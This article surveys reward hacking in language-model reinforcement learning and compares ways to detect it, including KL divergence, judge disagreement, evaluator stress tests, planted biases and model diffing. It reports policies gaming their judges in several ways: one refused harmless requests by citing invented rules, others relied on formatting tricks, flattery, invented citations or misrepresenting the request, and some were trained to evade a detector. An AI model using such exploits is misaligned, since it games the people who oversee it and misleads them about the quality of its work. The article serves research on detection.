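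KL did rise sharply in an unplanned case that Zhao and colleagues describe. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with a small KL penalty, using the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. The policy ended up answering 94% of questions with the same short introductory phrase, and the judge accepted about 90% of its responses. KL surged as responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. An exploit stands out in a per-token average when responses are this short, but the collapse in length would have revealed the problem without a reference model.

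### Exploits that nobody has listed

Exposure can only rank patterns that someone has already thought of. Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on one kind of task, and every pattern they tracked replaced the answer altogether. A larger policy might find something else. Planting also made the patterns far more common than they naturally were. In a check without planting, the policy wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 responses and never exploited the judge. The three control runs had the same outcome.

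*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. A Qwen3-4B policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge jumped from about 5% to 95% judged accuracy on a set of factual questions at around step 400. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text in a style that the judge accepted. The other models and reward mixtures in the same project showed no such jump. This fits the idea that the risk depends on both the policy and the judge, but it is a single case. An auditor could have measured the policy's exposure to this exploit only by suspecting the style beforehand.

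Exploits of style may also spread for a reason other than exposure. A heading or a favoured word can appear in a good response and be reinforced by the reward that the response deserves, whereas lone symbols and empty claims are never correct answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers gave a judge one bias at a time, such as a liking for certain words or for self-praise. Policies exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally began later when the favoured feature had been less common in good responses than in bad ones early in training. The researchers suggest that the features in the other two runs were too rare for the policy to find.

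Rare exploits are also hard to measure, because a few thousand samples may contain none. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to make them appear more often. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on known exploits, has the copy write the opening reasoning, and lets the original model continue from there. It then corrects for how unlikely the original model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

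Identifying a judge's errors requires some outside knowledge of which answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that a complete training record, including the policy's probabilities, cannot by itself reveal whether any accepted response is wrong. Training never uses correctness, so the record would be the same if every accepted response were right. The same limit applies to KL from the starting model, which can be calculated from such a record. The proof assumes that any accepted response could be wrong, which is more pessimistic than most audits need to be. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the judge on responses they already knew were wrong.

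## When other judges are fooled too, and tests that do not use a reference model

An auditor cannot tell from a training record alone that the judge accepted wrong answers, so they need outside evidence. A second judge can be a source of that evidence, but it may be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, describes a policy that learned to refuse harmless requests in a way that earned high scores from its training judge, a stronger judge kept out of training, and the judge of a public benchmark.

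### A gold judge with the same weakness

The study follows Gao and colleagues' design, with a large model in place of human raters. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored each response from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason before scoring, and their training had two stages. They first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then gave them a reward of 1 − e²/81, where e is the difference between their score and the gold judge's. An exact match received a reward of 1, and an error of three points received 0.89.

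Each judge then supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The main runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and had no KL penalty. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge hacked it. Most reached the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

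Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer who relied on the gold judge would have concluded that training had succeeded.

The researchers found the problem by reading the responses. The Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It cited a made-up rule against the request, then added text that praised the refusal and looked as if it came from outside the response. The policy did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge had already been instructed to treat responses designed to win a high score as very poor. The researchers tried several changes aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

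A training judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict whether it would lead to this outcome. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
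| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, first imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often but led to opposite results. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning made the difference, plausibly because the smaller judges copied its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to exploit them would also have learned to exploit the gold judge. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning from the gold judge produced policies with lower gold scores on average.

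### Success on Arena-Hard

The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. GPT-4.1 played no part in training, and the prompts and form of judgement differed from those used in training. After the benchmark's correction for style, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) but above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on a set of harder prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, compared with 8.2% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the same family.

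In a second experiment, the researchers used a judge that compared two responses at a time. A Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge of this kind scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, second only to o3 on both. Its responses misrepresented the user's request in ways that made them look better than the rival responses. GPT-4.1 tended to accept the invented requirements as real.

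The Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so an exploit that works on one judge does not always transfer to another. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models. A judge from another developer might have been harder to fool, but the Arena-Hard results all use GPT-4.1.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A second judge's approval is informative only if that judge would probably have rejected an exploit. Suppose an auditor thinks a high-scoring response is equally likely to be good or an exploit, and a second judge approves 90% of good responses. If it approves only 10% of exploits, its approval raises the chance that the response is good from 50% to 90%. If it approves 80% of exploits, the chance rises only to 53%.

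The auditor can measure the first of these rates on ordinary responses, but the second depends on exploits that nobody has identified yet. Training also selects for responses that fool the first judge. If the two judges share errors, those responses will fool the second judge more often than a test on ordinary responses would suggest.

Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong. The rubric experiments use this signal in their exploitation rate, which counts newly credited criteria that a three-model panel rejected.

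Shared errors can also keep an exploit from showing up in plots of gold reward against KL. In the runs with reasoning judges, gold reward kept rising while the policy learned to refuse, so the plot would have given no reason to stop training.

#### Would distance from the starting model have helped?

The study reports no KL measurements, so we don't know how far the refusing policy moved from its starting model. Its only experiment with a KL penalty used a non-reasoning judge.

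The bound on the KL of an exploit gives a rough estimate of the drift. If the starting model would write such a refusal to a harmless request once in a million times, a policy that refuses every time has a KL of at least 13.8 nats from it. Useful training can cause drift of a similar size, especially in a long run with no penalty. The exploit's true KL was probably higher than this bound, because the policy also learned the particular text that accompanied each refusal.

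A per-token average could hide much of this. The printed example repeats the same claims many times, and language models predict repeated text easily, so both models may assign high probability to the later repetitions. Comparing how often the two models refuse harmless requests would have shown the change more clearly than KL, but the auditor would have had to think of counting refusals.

### Evaluator Stress Tests

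Instead of asking whether the policy has changed, an auditor can edit a response and see which edits change its score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use this to look for responses that score well because of their layout. The test has four steps:

1. Rewrite the response five times with a different layout but the same meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The length must stay within 5% of the original.
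2. Rewrite it five times with the same layout but different wording, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.
3. Have the judge score every version. Let F be the average drop in score after a change of layout, and C the average drop after a change of content.
4. Calculate G = F/(F + C + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and flag the response if G is above 0.6.

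Suppose the original response scores 8, the versions with a new layout average 6.5, and those with new content average 7.5. Then F is 1.5, C is 0.5 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the response.

Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the meaning too much, and people judged the accepted rewrites equivalent to the originals 87% of the time. But a paraphrase that preserves the meaning should barely change the score, whether or not the response is an exploit, so G is unstable when the layout edit also has little effect. If a new layout lowers the score by 0.02 points and a paraphrase lowers it by 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags a response whose layout barely affects its score.

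C can also be negative. In the paper's example of a layout exploit, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, so G is about 1.6. The paper, however, describes G as lying between 0 and 1. Requiring a minimum value of F as well as a high ratio would be safer.

Akter and colleagues also offer a proof that the judge has overrated any response with a high G, but it only works if the judge does not underrate the version with the new layout. Suppose a response deserves 8 in any layout. The judge correctly gives it 8 with bullet points but only 6 as plain paragraphs, and paraphrases of the response average 7.5. G is then 0.8, although the original score of 8 was right. A high G shows that layout affects the judge's score, but the auditor still has to find out which of the two scores is wrong.

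#### Results on language models

The full system for language models combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The other looks for correct answers supported by invalid reasoning.

Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarisation, following instructions, safety and long answers with citations. They used two training methods and two judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, for a total of 32 combinations of model size, task, method and judge. Three people labelled 1,200 instances, 300 for each task, and judged about 17% to be exploits.

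Precision is the share of flagged cases that are exploits, and recall is the share of exploits that the detector flags. The paper's headline figures are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. These match its results for one set of summarisation runs with GPT-4 as the judge. Several of its tables give lower figures for all 1,200 instances, with 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Based on these lower figures, the detector caught about 154 of 205 exploits and raised about 61 false alarms.

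| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 |
| KL regularisation | 64.1% | 66.4% | 0.652 |
| Disagreement between judges | 67% | 66% | 0.66 |
| System without the stress test | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |
| Judge with instructions to resist exploits | 71.3% | 68.7% | 0.700 |
| Full system | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Full system plus the instructed judge | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.789 |

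The full system did better than KL regularisation, but the comparison is hard to interpret because that term normally means a penalty during training, and it is unclear what quantity the researchers used to flag a response. The stress test added 4 percentage points to F1, so most of the system's performance came from the other detectors.

Disagreement between judges did about as well as KL in this test. It flagged two-thirds of the exploits, and two-thirds of its flags were correct. The exploits mostly involved length, layout and hedging, and GPT-4 was easier to exploit than Llama 3 in every task. Disagreement would be less useful for exploits that both judges overrate, such as the Llama policy's refusals.

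Instructing the judge to resist exploits reduced their frequency from 19.2% to 12.4%. Such instructions can therefore help with common exploits, even though they failed against the Llama policy's refusals.

#### Exploits that layout does not affect

The stress test works poorly when the exploit survives both kinds of rewriting. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples for each of three such exploits and compared them with exploits that depended on layout. The table gives recall.

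| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation with human ratings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The system catches falsehoods and flattery mainly by tracking a correlation with human ratings. Akter and colleagues say that it needs human labels only for the first five checkpoints and for occasional recalibration. But tracking this correlation ordinarily requires new ratings as the policy changes, so a developer should probably plan for more labels than that.

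Another test used policies trained to keep exploiting the judge while evading the stress test. Precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%, and the false positive rate more than doubled, to 12.3%. Pan and colleagues had warned that detectors could weaken in this way.

The extra computation added about 2.1% to training time. Each tested response needs ten rewrites and ten more scores, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many responses the auditor tests. The researchers estimate that a run with ten checkpoints needs about 25 minutes of human checking.

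#### Results on games and simulated robots

The second dataset contains 2,156 episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Three experts labelled the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The system achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, for an F1 of 0.80.

One baseline used a reference policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations and flagged an episode if the agent's KL divergence from that policy exceeded 2 nats. Its F1 was 0.705 and its AUROC 0.721, compared with 0.808 for the full system. The baseline slightly outperformed three general-purpose anomaly detectors, whose F1 ranged from 0.653 to 0.696.

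The comparison was unequal because two of the full system's six detectors use the true reward. One compares it with the proxy reward, and the other tracks the correlation between the two. Polynomaly's detectors did not have access to the true reward. When an auditor can observe the true reward, a fall in it is already strong evidence of hacking, so we can learn little from these results about cases where only the proxy is available.

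### CHERRL: planting a bias to date the hack

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, which makes it hard to test whether a detector gives an early warning. The experiments with planted biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addressed this with an environment called CHERRL. The reward is

reward = clean score + α · b

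The clean score comes from an ordinary judge that applies the rubric. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and sets b to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The main experiments used α = 0.5. Because the environment records both parts, researchers can see how much of any increase in reward comes from the planted bias.

The average gap between the reward and the clean score is 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature. CHERRL dates the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals cross their thresholds. The gap must reach 0.08 to 0.12, which means 16% to 24% of responses earn the bonus, and a separate text-matching rule must find the feature in 15% to 30% of the responses with nearly perfect rewards.

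The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most common starting step as the reference date, with the earliest and latest results giving a range. For one lexical bias, the range was only steps 91 to 95. For a bias towards a particular three-part format, it was steps 301 to 443, because the policy adopted the format gradually. The format was also harder to produce. When asked directly to use it, the policy complied only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

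#### The effect on other benchmarks

The policy in these runs was Qwen3-4B, trained on either instruction following or medical questions. Policies that learned to hack usually did worse in the area they were trained on than policies trained on the clean score alone. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the starting model scored 31.7, the policy trained on the clean score alone scored 33.3, and the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7.

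On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, the starting model 10.3, and the cleanly trained policy 8.5. The differences are small and may be noise, but a developer who checked only this benchmark would have seen no sign of a problem. The researchers suggest that some of the learned habits happened to raise scores from the benchmark's judge.

#### How closely the detector found the date

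The detector is the language-model agent described earlier, which reads a run's logs and compares early checkpoints with late ones. It has access to the combined reward but not to the clean score, the bonus or the planted bias. The table covers the six runs in which the policy learned the exploit.

| Detector | Runs flagged | Total error, steps | Steps outside the reference ranges | Cost per run |
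|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 3 | 217 | 172 | $0.003 |

The fixed monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six runs, so its error totals cover only the three it flagged. A version that also received the reward missed three runs too and was less accurate on the others. The agent could search the whole log. Its errors totaled 120 steps, of which 82 came from the run where the format changed gradually, and its estimate for that run was still within the reference range.

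The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what caused it. It described the planted tone bias, which favoured kind wishes, as padding with commentary about the answer. It labelled another run as length inflation, although the evidence it cited included the favoured closing phrase. A developer repairing the judge would still have to read the responses.

All six test runs contained a hack, so the false positive rate could not be measured. Each run had one simple planted bias with a fixed bonus, and most of these biases left obvious traces in the text. A policy that learned to make subtle factual errors might leave no pattern that the agent would try to count.

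### What each test needs and what it misses

The three tests need less access to the model than KL does, because they use only text and scores.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between judges | A second judge | One more score per response | Exploits that fool both judges |
| Stress test | Access to the training judge and a way to rewrite responses | Ten rewrites and ten scores per response | Exploits that survive rewriting |
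| Agent reading logs | Responses and rewards from many checkpoints | About 1.7 million tokens per run | Exploits present from the start, or with no visible pattern |
| KL from the starting model | Both models' probabilities | One pass through the reference model per response | Exploits that the starting model already used often |

The stress test is most useful where KL is weakest. If the starting model used bullet points in 30% of its answers and the trained policy uses them in all of them, the change can add as little as 1.2 nats of KL, which KL from other improvements could easily hide. The stress test doesn't depend on how often the starting model used bullet points, so it could flag the responses even if that model had always used them. However, it may also flag useful formatting. Akter and colleagues found it harder to separate useful formatting from reward hacking in instruction following,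 where a clear structure can improve the response.

KL is the better test for exploits that survive a change of layout, such as invented citations. If a policy invents citations much more often than its starting model did, KL must rise, however judges score the answers. The rise would not show that the citations were false, but it could give an auditor a reason to check some of them. The same applies to the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1. An agent reading the logs would probably have noticed those refusals too, unless the text that misled the judges also misled the agent.

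CHERRL would allow a direct test of KL as an early warning. Researchers could measure whether KL rises around the reference date in the six hacked runs, and whether it rises just as much in the two runs where the policy never learned the planted bias. KL was not among the detectors the study compared.

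## Counting words against an earlier model: OpenAI's goblins and two smaller studies

The simplest way to compare two models is to collect text from both and count how often something appears. Counting doesn't require the models' probabilities, so it also works on closed models, where outsiders can see only the outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors, which the company traced to one of its own reward signals.

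### From complaints to a reward signal

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked the team to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. Its account gives no underlying rates, and a rare word that becomes 2.75 times as common may still be rare. A single use of the word in one answer does no harm. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

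With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI split the counts by the personality users had selected in ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the word should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

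The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but the word also seemed to become more common from one release to the next, so the researchers suspected the training. They compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

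This last comparison links the habit to a reward, which the word counts alone could not do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would show how much the word itself changed the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or say how it computed the reward, although a signal that measures how nerdy a text sounds probably comes from a learned judge.

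### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model uses the same weights for all its responses. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions.

Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 4% of Nerdy responses and from 0.02% to 0.08% of the rest. The Nerdy rate is 50 times the other both before and after the rise. Comparing the two conditions at a single checkpoint would show that the habit was more common in Nerdy responses, but seeing that it was growing in both would require an earlier checkpoint.

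The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often reuse text from one model to fine-tune another. If some rewarded responses contain a tic, the policy writes it more often, more examples enter the fine-tuning data, and the next model starts with the habit. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, the researchers found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics.

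GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. It still had the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a stopgap, the company also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction bans talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

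This sequence makes the choice of reference model important. GPT-5.5 had probably learned some of the habit from its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began, so measuring drift from that starting checkpoint would have understated the change. GPT-5.4 would also have been a poor reference because it already had the habit. An auditor would have needed a model from before GPT-5.1, or perhaps an older one, since the company says the habit may have started earlier.

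### Why a total divergence would miss the word

No failing evaluation or unusual training metric had revealed the problem. OpenAI does not say whether it tracked KL, but KL would probably not have helped.

If a word appears in one response in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common, the change can add as little as 0.0001 nats to the divergence between the two models, by the least-KL bound. But an auditor who collects a million responses from each model will find the word in about 100 from the earlier model and 275 from the later one, a difference of nine standard errors.

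The same million responses would give a much less precise estimate of KL. If the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of 5 nats, the standard error of their average is 0.005 nats, which is 50 times the word's contribution. More samples would reduce this error but not separate the word's contribution from that of the other changes between the two releases.

A word count still needs a fair comparison. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. They argue that frequency alone cannot identify a tic, and that the baseline should be text with a similar purpose and audience. If more people had started asking ChatGPT about fantasy games, "goblin" would have become more common without any change in the model. OpenAI left frogs off its list of tics because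 most mentions of them turned out to be legitimate in context.

Giving both models the same prompts solves much of this problem if the earlier model is still available. It may not be, even if the service still has the same name. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with a less repetitive version under the same name. Outside auditors should therefore save dated outputs from any model they may later want as a reference.

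### Vocabulary checks in SAGA

Some checks measure vocabulary in general instead of counting a particular word. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Human preference data are scarce in these languages, so the judge was a parser, which analyses sentence structure. The Danish and Norwegian parsers are learned models, while the Icelandic one is based on an explicit grammar.

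The policy wrote several continuations of a short opening. The reward combined the parser's assessment with a measure of lexical variety, and DPO then trained the policy on pairs of continuations whose rewards differed enough. Before evaluating a trained model, the researchers ran three checks on 200 held-out prompts and flagged the model if it failed any of them:

- **Parser gap above 0.20.** The gap is the share of sentences that the training parser accepts, minus a quality score from Stanza, a second parser trained on different data.
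- **Lexical variety more than 0.10 below the base model's.** Variety is the average share of distinct words in a moving window of 20 tokens.
- **Repetition above 0.15.** This is the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that are repeats.

Only the check on lexical variety uses a reference model. The parser gap measures disagreement between two judges by subtracting a quality score from an acceptance rate, so even a sound model may have a large gap. The untrained Icelandic model had a gap of 0.465, because Stanza's Icelandic parser had learned from texts written between the 10th and 18th centuries. For Icelandic, the researchers therefore flagged a model if, compared with the base model, the training parser accepted its output more often and Stanza accepted it less often.

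The table shows how often each parser accepted at least one sentence in a continuation. GRPO and sDPO, a variant of DPO, score new responses at every training step.

| Model | Training parser | Stanza | Gap | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, base | 80.0% | 86.5% | not reported | – |
| Danish, DPO | 73.5% | 88.0% | 0.226 | yes |
| Danish, GRPO | 88.5% | 86.5% | 0.202 | yes |
| Danish, sDPO | 85.0% | 88.0% | 0.175 | no |
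| Danish, SAGA, fourth pass | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.072 | no |
| Icelandic, base | 70.4% | 75.8% | 0.465 | – |
| Icelandic, GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0.488 | yes |
| Icelandic, sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% | 0.491 | yes |
| Icelandic, SAGA, first pass | 88.7% | 80.3% | 0.462 | no |
| Icelandic, SAGA, second pass | 85.4% | 72.0% | not reported | no |

The flag on the Danish DPO model looks like a false alarm. The training parser accepted its output less often than the base model's, while Stanza accepted it slightly more often. Reward hacking should produce the opposite pattern. The Danish GRPO model exceeded the threshold by only 0.002. An acceptance rate near 88%, measured on 200 prompts, has a standard error of about 0.02, so the checks can hardly distinguish this model from the unflagged sDPO model.

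The Icelandic results are also close. The GRPO model's Stanza score fell by one percentage point, and the standard error of the difference is about three points if the samples are independent. The sDPO model's Stanza score fell by four points, while its score on the training parser rose by more than 12 points. SAGA's own second pass also meets the Icelandic rule, but Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues do not flag it. They do flag an Icelandic run with another base model, Phi-4, where the gap of 0.563 was larger than any in the table.

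Lexical variety contributed little to these alarms. The flagged Danish DPO and GRPO models had the same variety as their base model, 0.899. In another Danish run, which used the parser's score alone as the reward, variety fell from 0.903 to 0.831 but stayed within the limit. The parser gap triggered that alarm. The lexical check clearly worked once, when the researchers replaced graded scores with yes-or-no verdicts and variety fell to 0.66.

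SAGA's full reward includes lexical variety, so training directly encourages it, and a normal value is weak evidence that the policy is sound. Native speakers' judgements are more convincing. Excluding ties, they preferred SAGA's output to the base model's in 80% of comparisons for Icelandic and 69% for Danish, but had no clear preference for Norwegian.

### When nearly every answer starts with "Unfortunately"

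A policy can develop a conspicuous habit and still give truthful answers. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on prompts containing sensitive facts that a truthful answer would disclose. They simulated a cheap labeller who preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time. When a lie detector flagged the lie from the model's activations, a more careful labeller made the choice and preferred the lie only about 12% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

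To look for reward hacking, the researchers asked GPT-4o to score batches of responses for strange text and repeated templates, and to summarise the patterns. The Llama models showed mild patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with a stock offer of more information. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately". It usually continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later turned to "However".

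Many of these responses were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had found a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. The opening may also have come from the truthful training examples, since disclosing a sensitive fact often means giving bad news. Scoring the same answers with and without the opening would help distinguish these explanations.

It is unclear from the study's KL figures whether the habit began before or during reinforcement learning. The training algorithm held the policy's KL divergence from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred responses near 0.15 nats. If this figure covers whole responses and the final policy used the opening 95% of the time, the least-KL bound implies that the fine-tuned model already used it in at least about three-quarters of responses. If the figure is a per-token average, reinforcement learning could have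 made the opening common even if the fine-tuned model almost never used it.

In either case, counting "Unfortunately" would reveal the template but not which answers were false. The researchers measured deception separately by having GPT-4o classify the responses.

### Finding differences that nobody has thought to count

Someone has to know which words to count. OpenAI included "goblin" in its first check because one researcher happened to notice it. An auditor could count every word instead. The rise from 100 to 275 in the earlier example would stand out even among 100,000 words, but so would many harmless differences between two releases. Counting single words would also miss an exploit such as flattery, which a model can phrase in many ways.

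Automated methods try to describe the differences in ordinary language. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested one that works as follows:

1. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence. The method drops groups in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.
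4. Gemini tests each summary on answers to 500 new prompts, without being told which model should match it.

The last step measures the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears (frequency) and the share of those cases in which the expected model shows it more strongly (accuracy).

The researchers compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. The automated method identified greater use of tables in the preview, with a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The use of LaTeX, a notation for equations, also rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The researchers used the automated description to decide what to count.

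Kempf and colleagues also tested models with known changes. They used the method to compare a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with the original, and correctly found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. This behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts (17 of 500), but the judge picked the right model every time.

The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to reveal this assumption, and even on those it appeared in less than 7% of responses, with no significant difference from the original model. A word that appears in 2.75 responses per 10,000 would be just as hard to find, since it would turn up about once in every four runs of 1,000 prompts. Prompts with the Nerdy personality's instructions would have made goblins much easier to find, but an auditor would first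 have had to suspect that personality.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method. One language model read the responses of all the models being compared, and a sparse autoencoder turned that model's activations into about 61,500 labelled features. The researchers then looked for features that appeared more often in one model's responses than in another's. This cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model compare the responses, and found larger differences on average. Kempf and colleagues' improved language-model method did about equally well and usually described behaviour at a more useful level, for example as "tables" instead of the punctuation that forms them.

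Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to 10,000 examples used to fine-tune a model called Tulu 3. They found that responses to certain maths prompts tended to contain the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests showed that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it on coding problems too. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the data, not from a learned judge. Still, the same kind of search might find an unexpected tic in fine-tuning data before the next model is trained on it.

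KL can also locate differences between models instead of adding them up. In a further experiment, Kempf and colleagues calculated the KL between two models' next-token distributions at each position in a response, then divided it by the sum of the distributions' entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is about the next token. At the positions with the highest scores, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked a judge to describe the differences.

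These mostly concerned formatting, such as whether a model put one dollar sign or two around an equation. Dividing by entropy may partly explain this. If one model gives 99% probability to one heading style and the other gives 99% to a second style, the score is about 40. If both models are choosing among many possible nouns for a metaphor, with entropies of 3 nats each and a KL of 1 nat, the score is only 0.17. An increase in goblin metaphors would therefore probably rank far below a change in heading style.

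None of these experiments tested a policy that had learned to exploit a judge, and describing a difference does not show that the judge overrated it. But a developer with access to the training outputs could check each difference as OpenAI checked "goblin", by comparing rewards for outputs with and without it on the same task.
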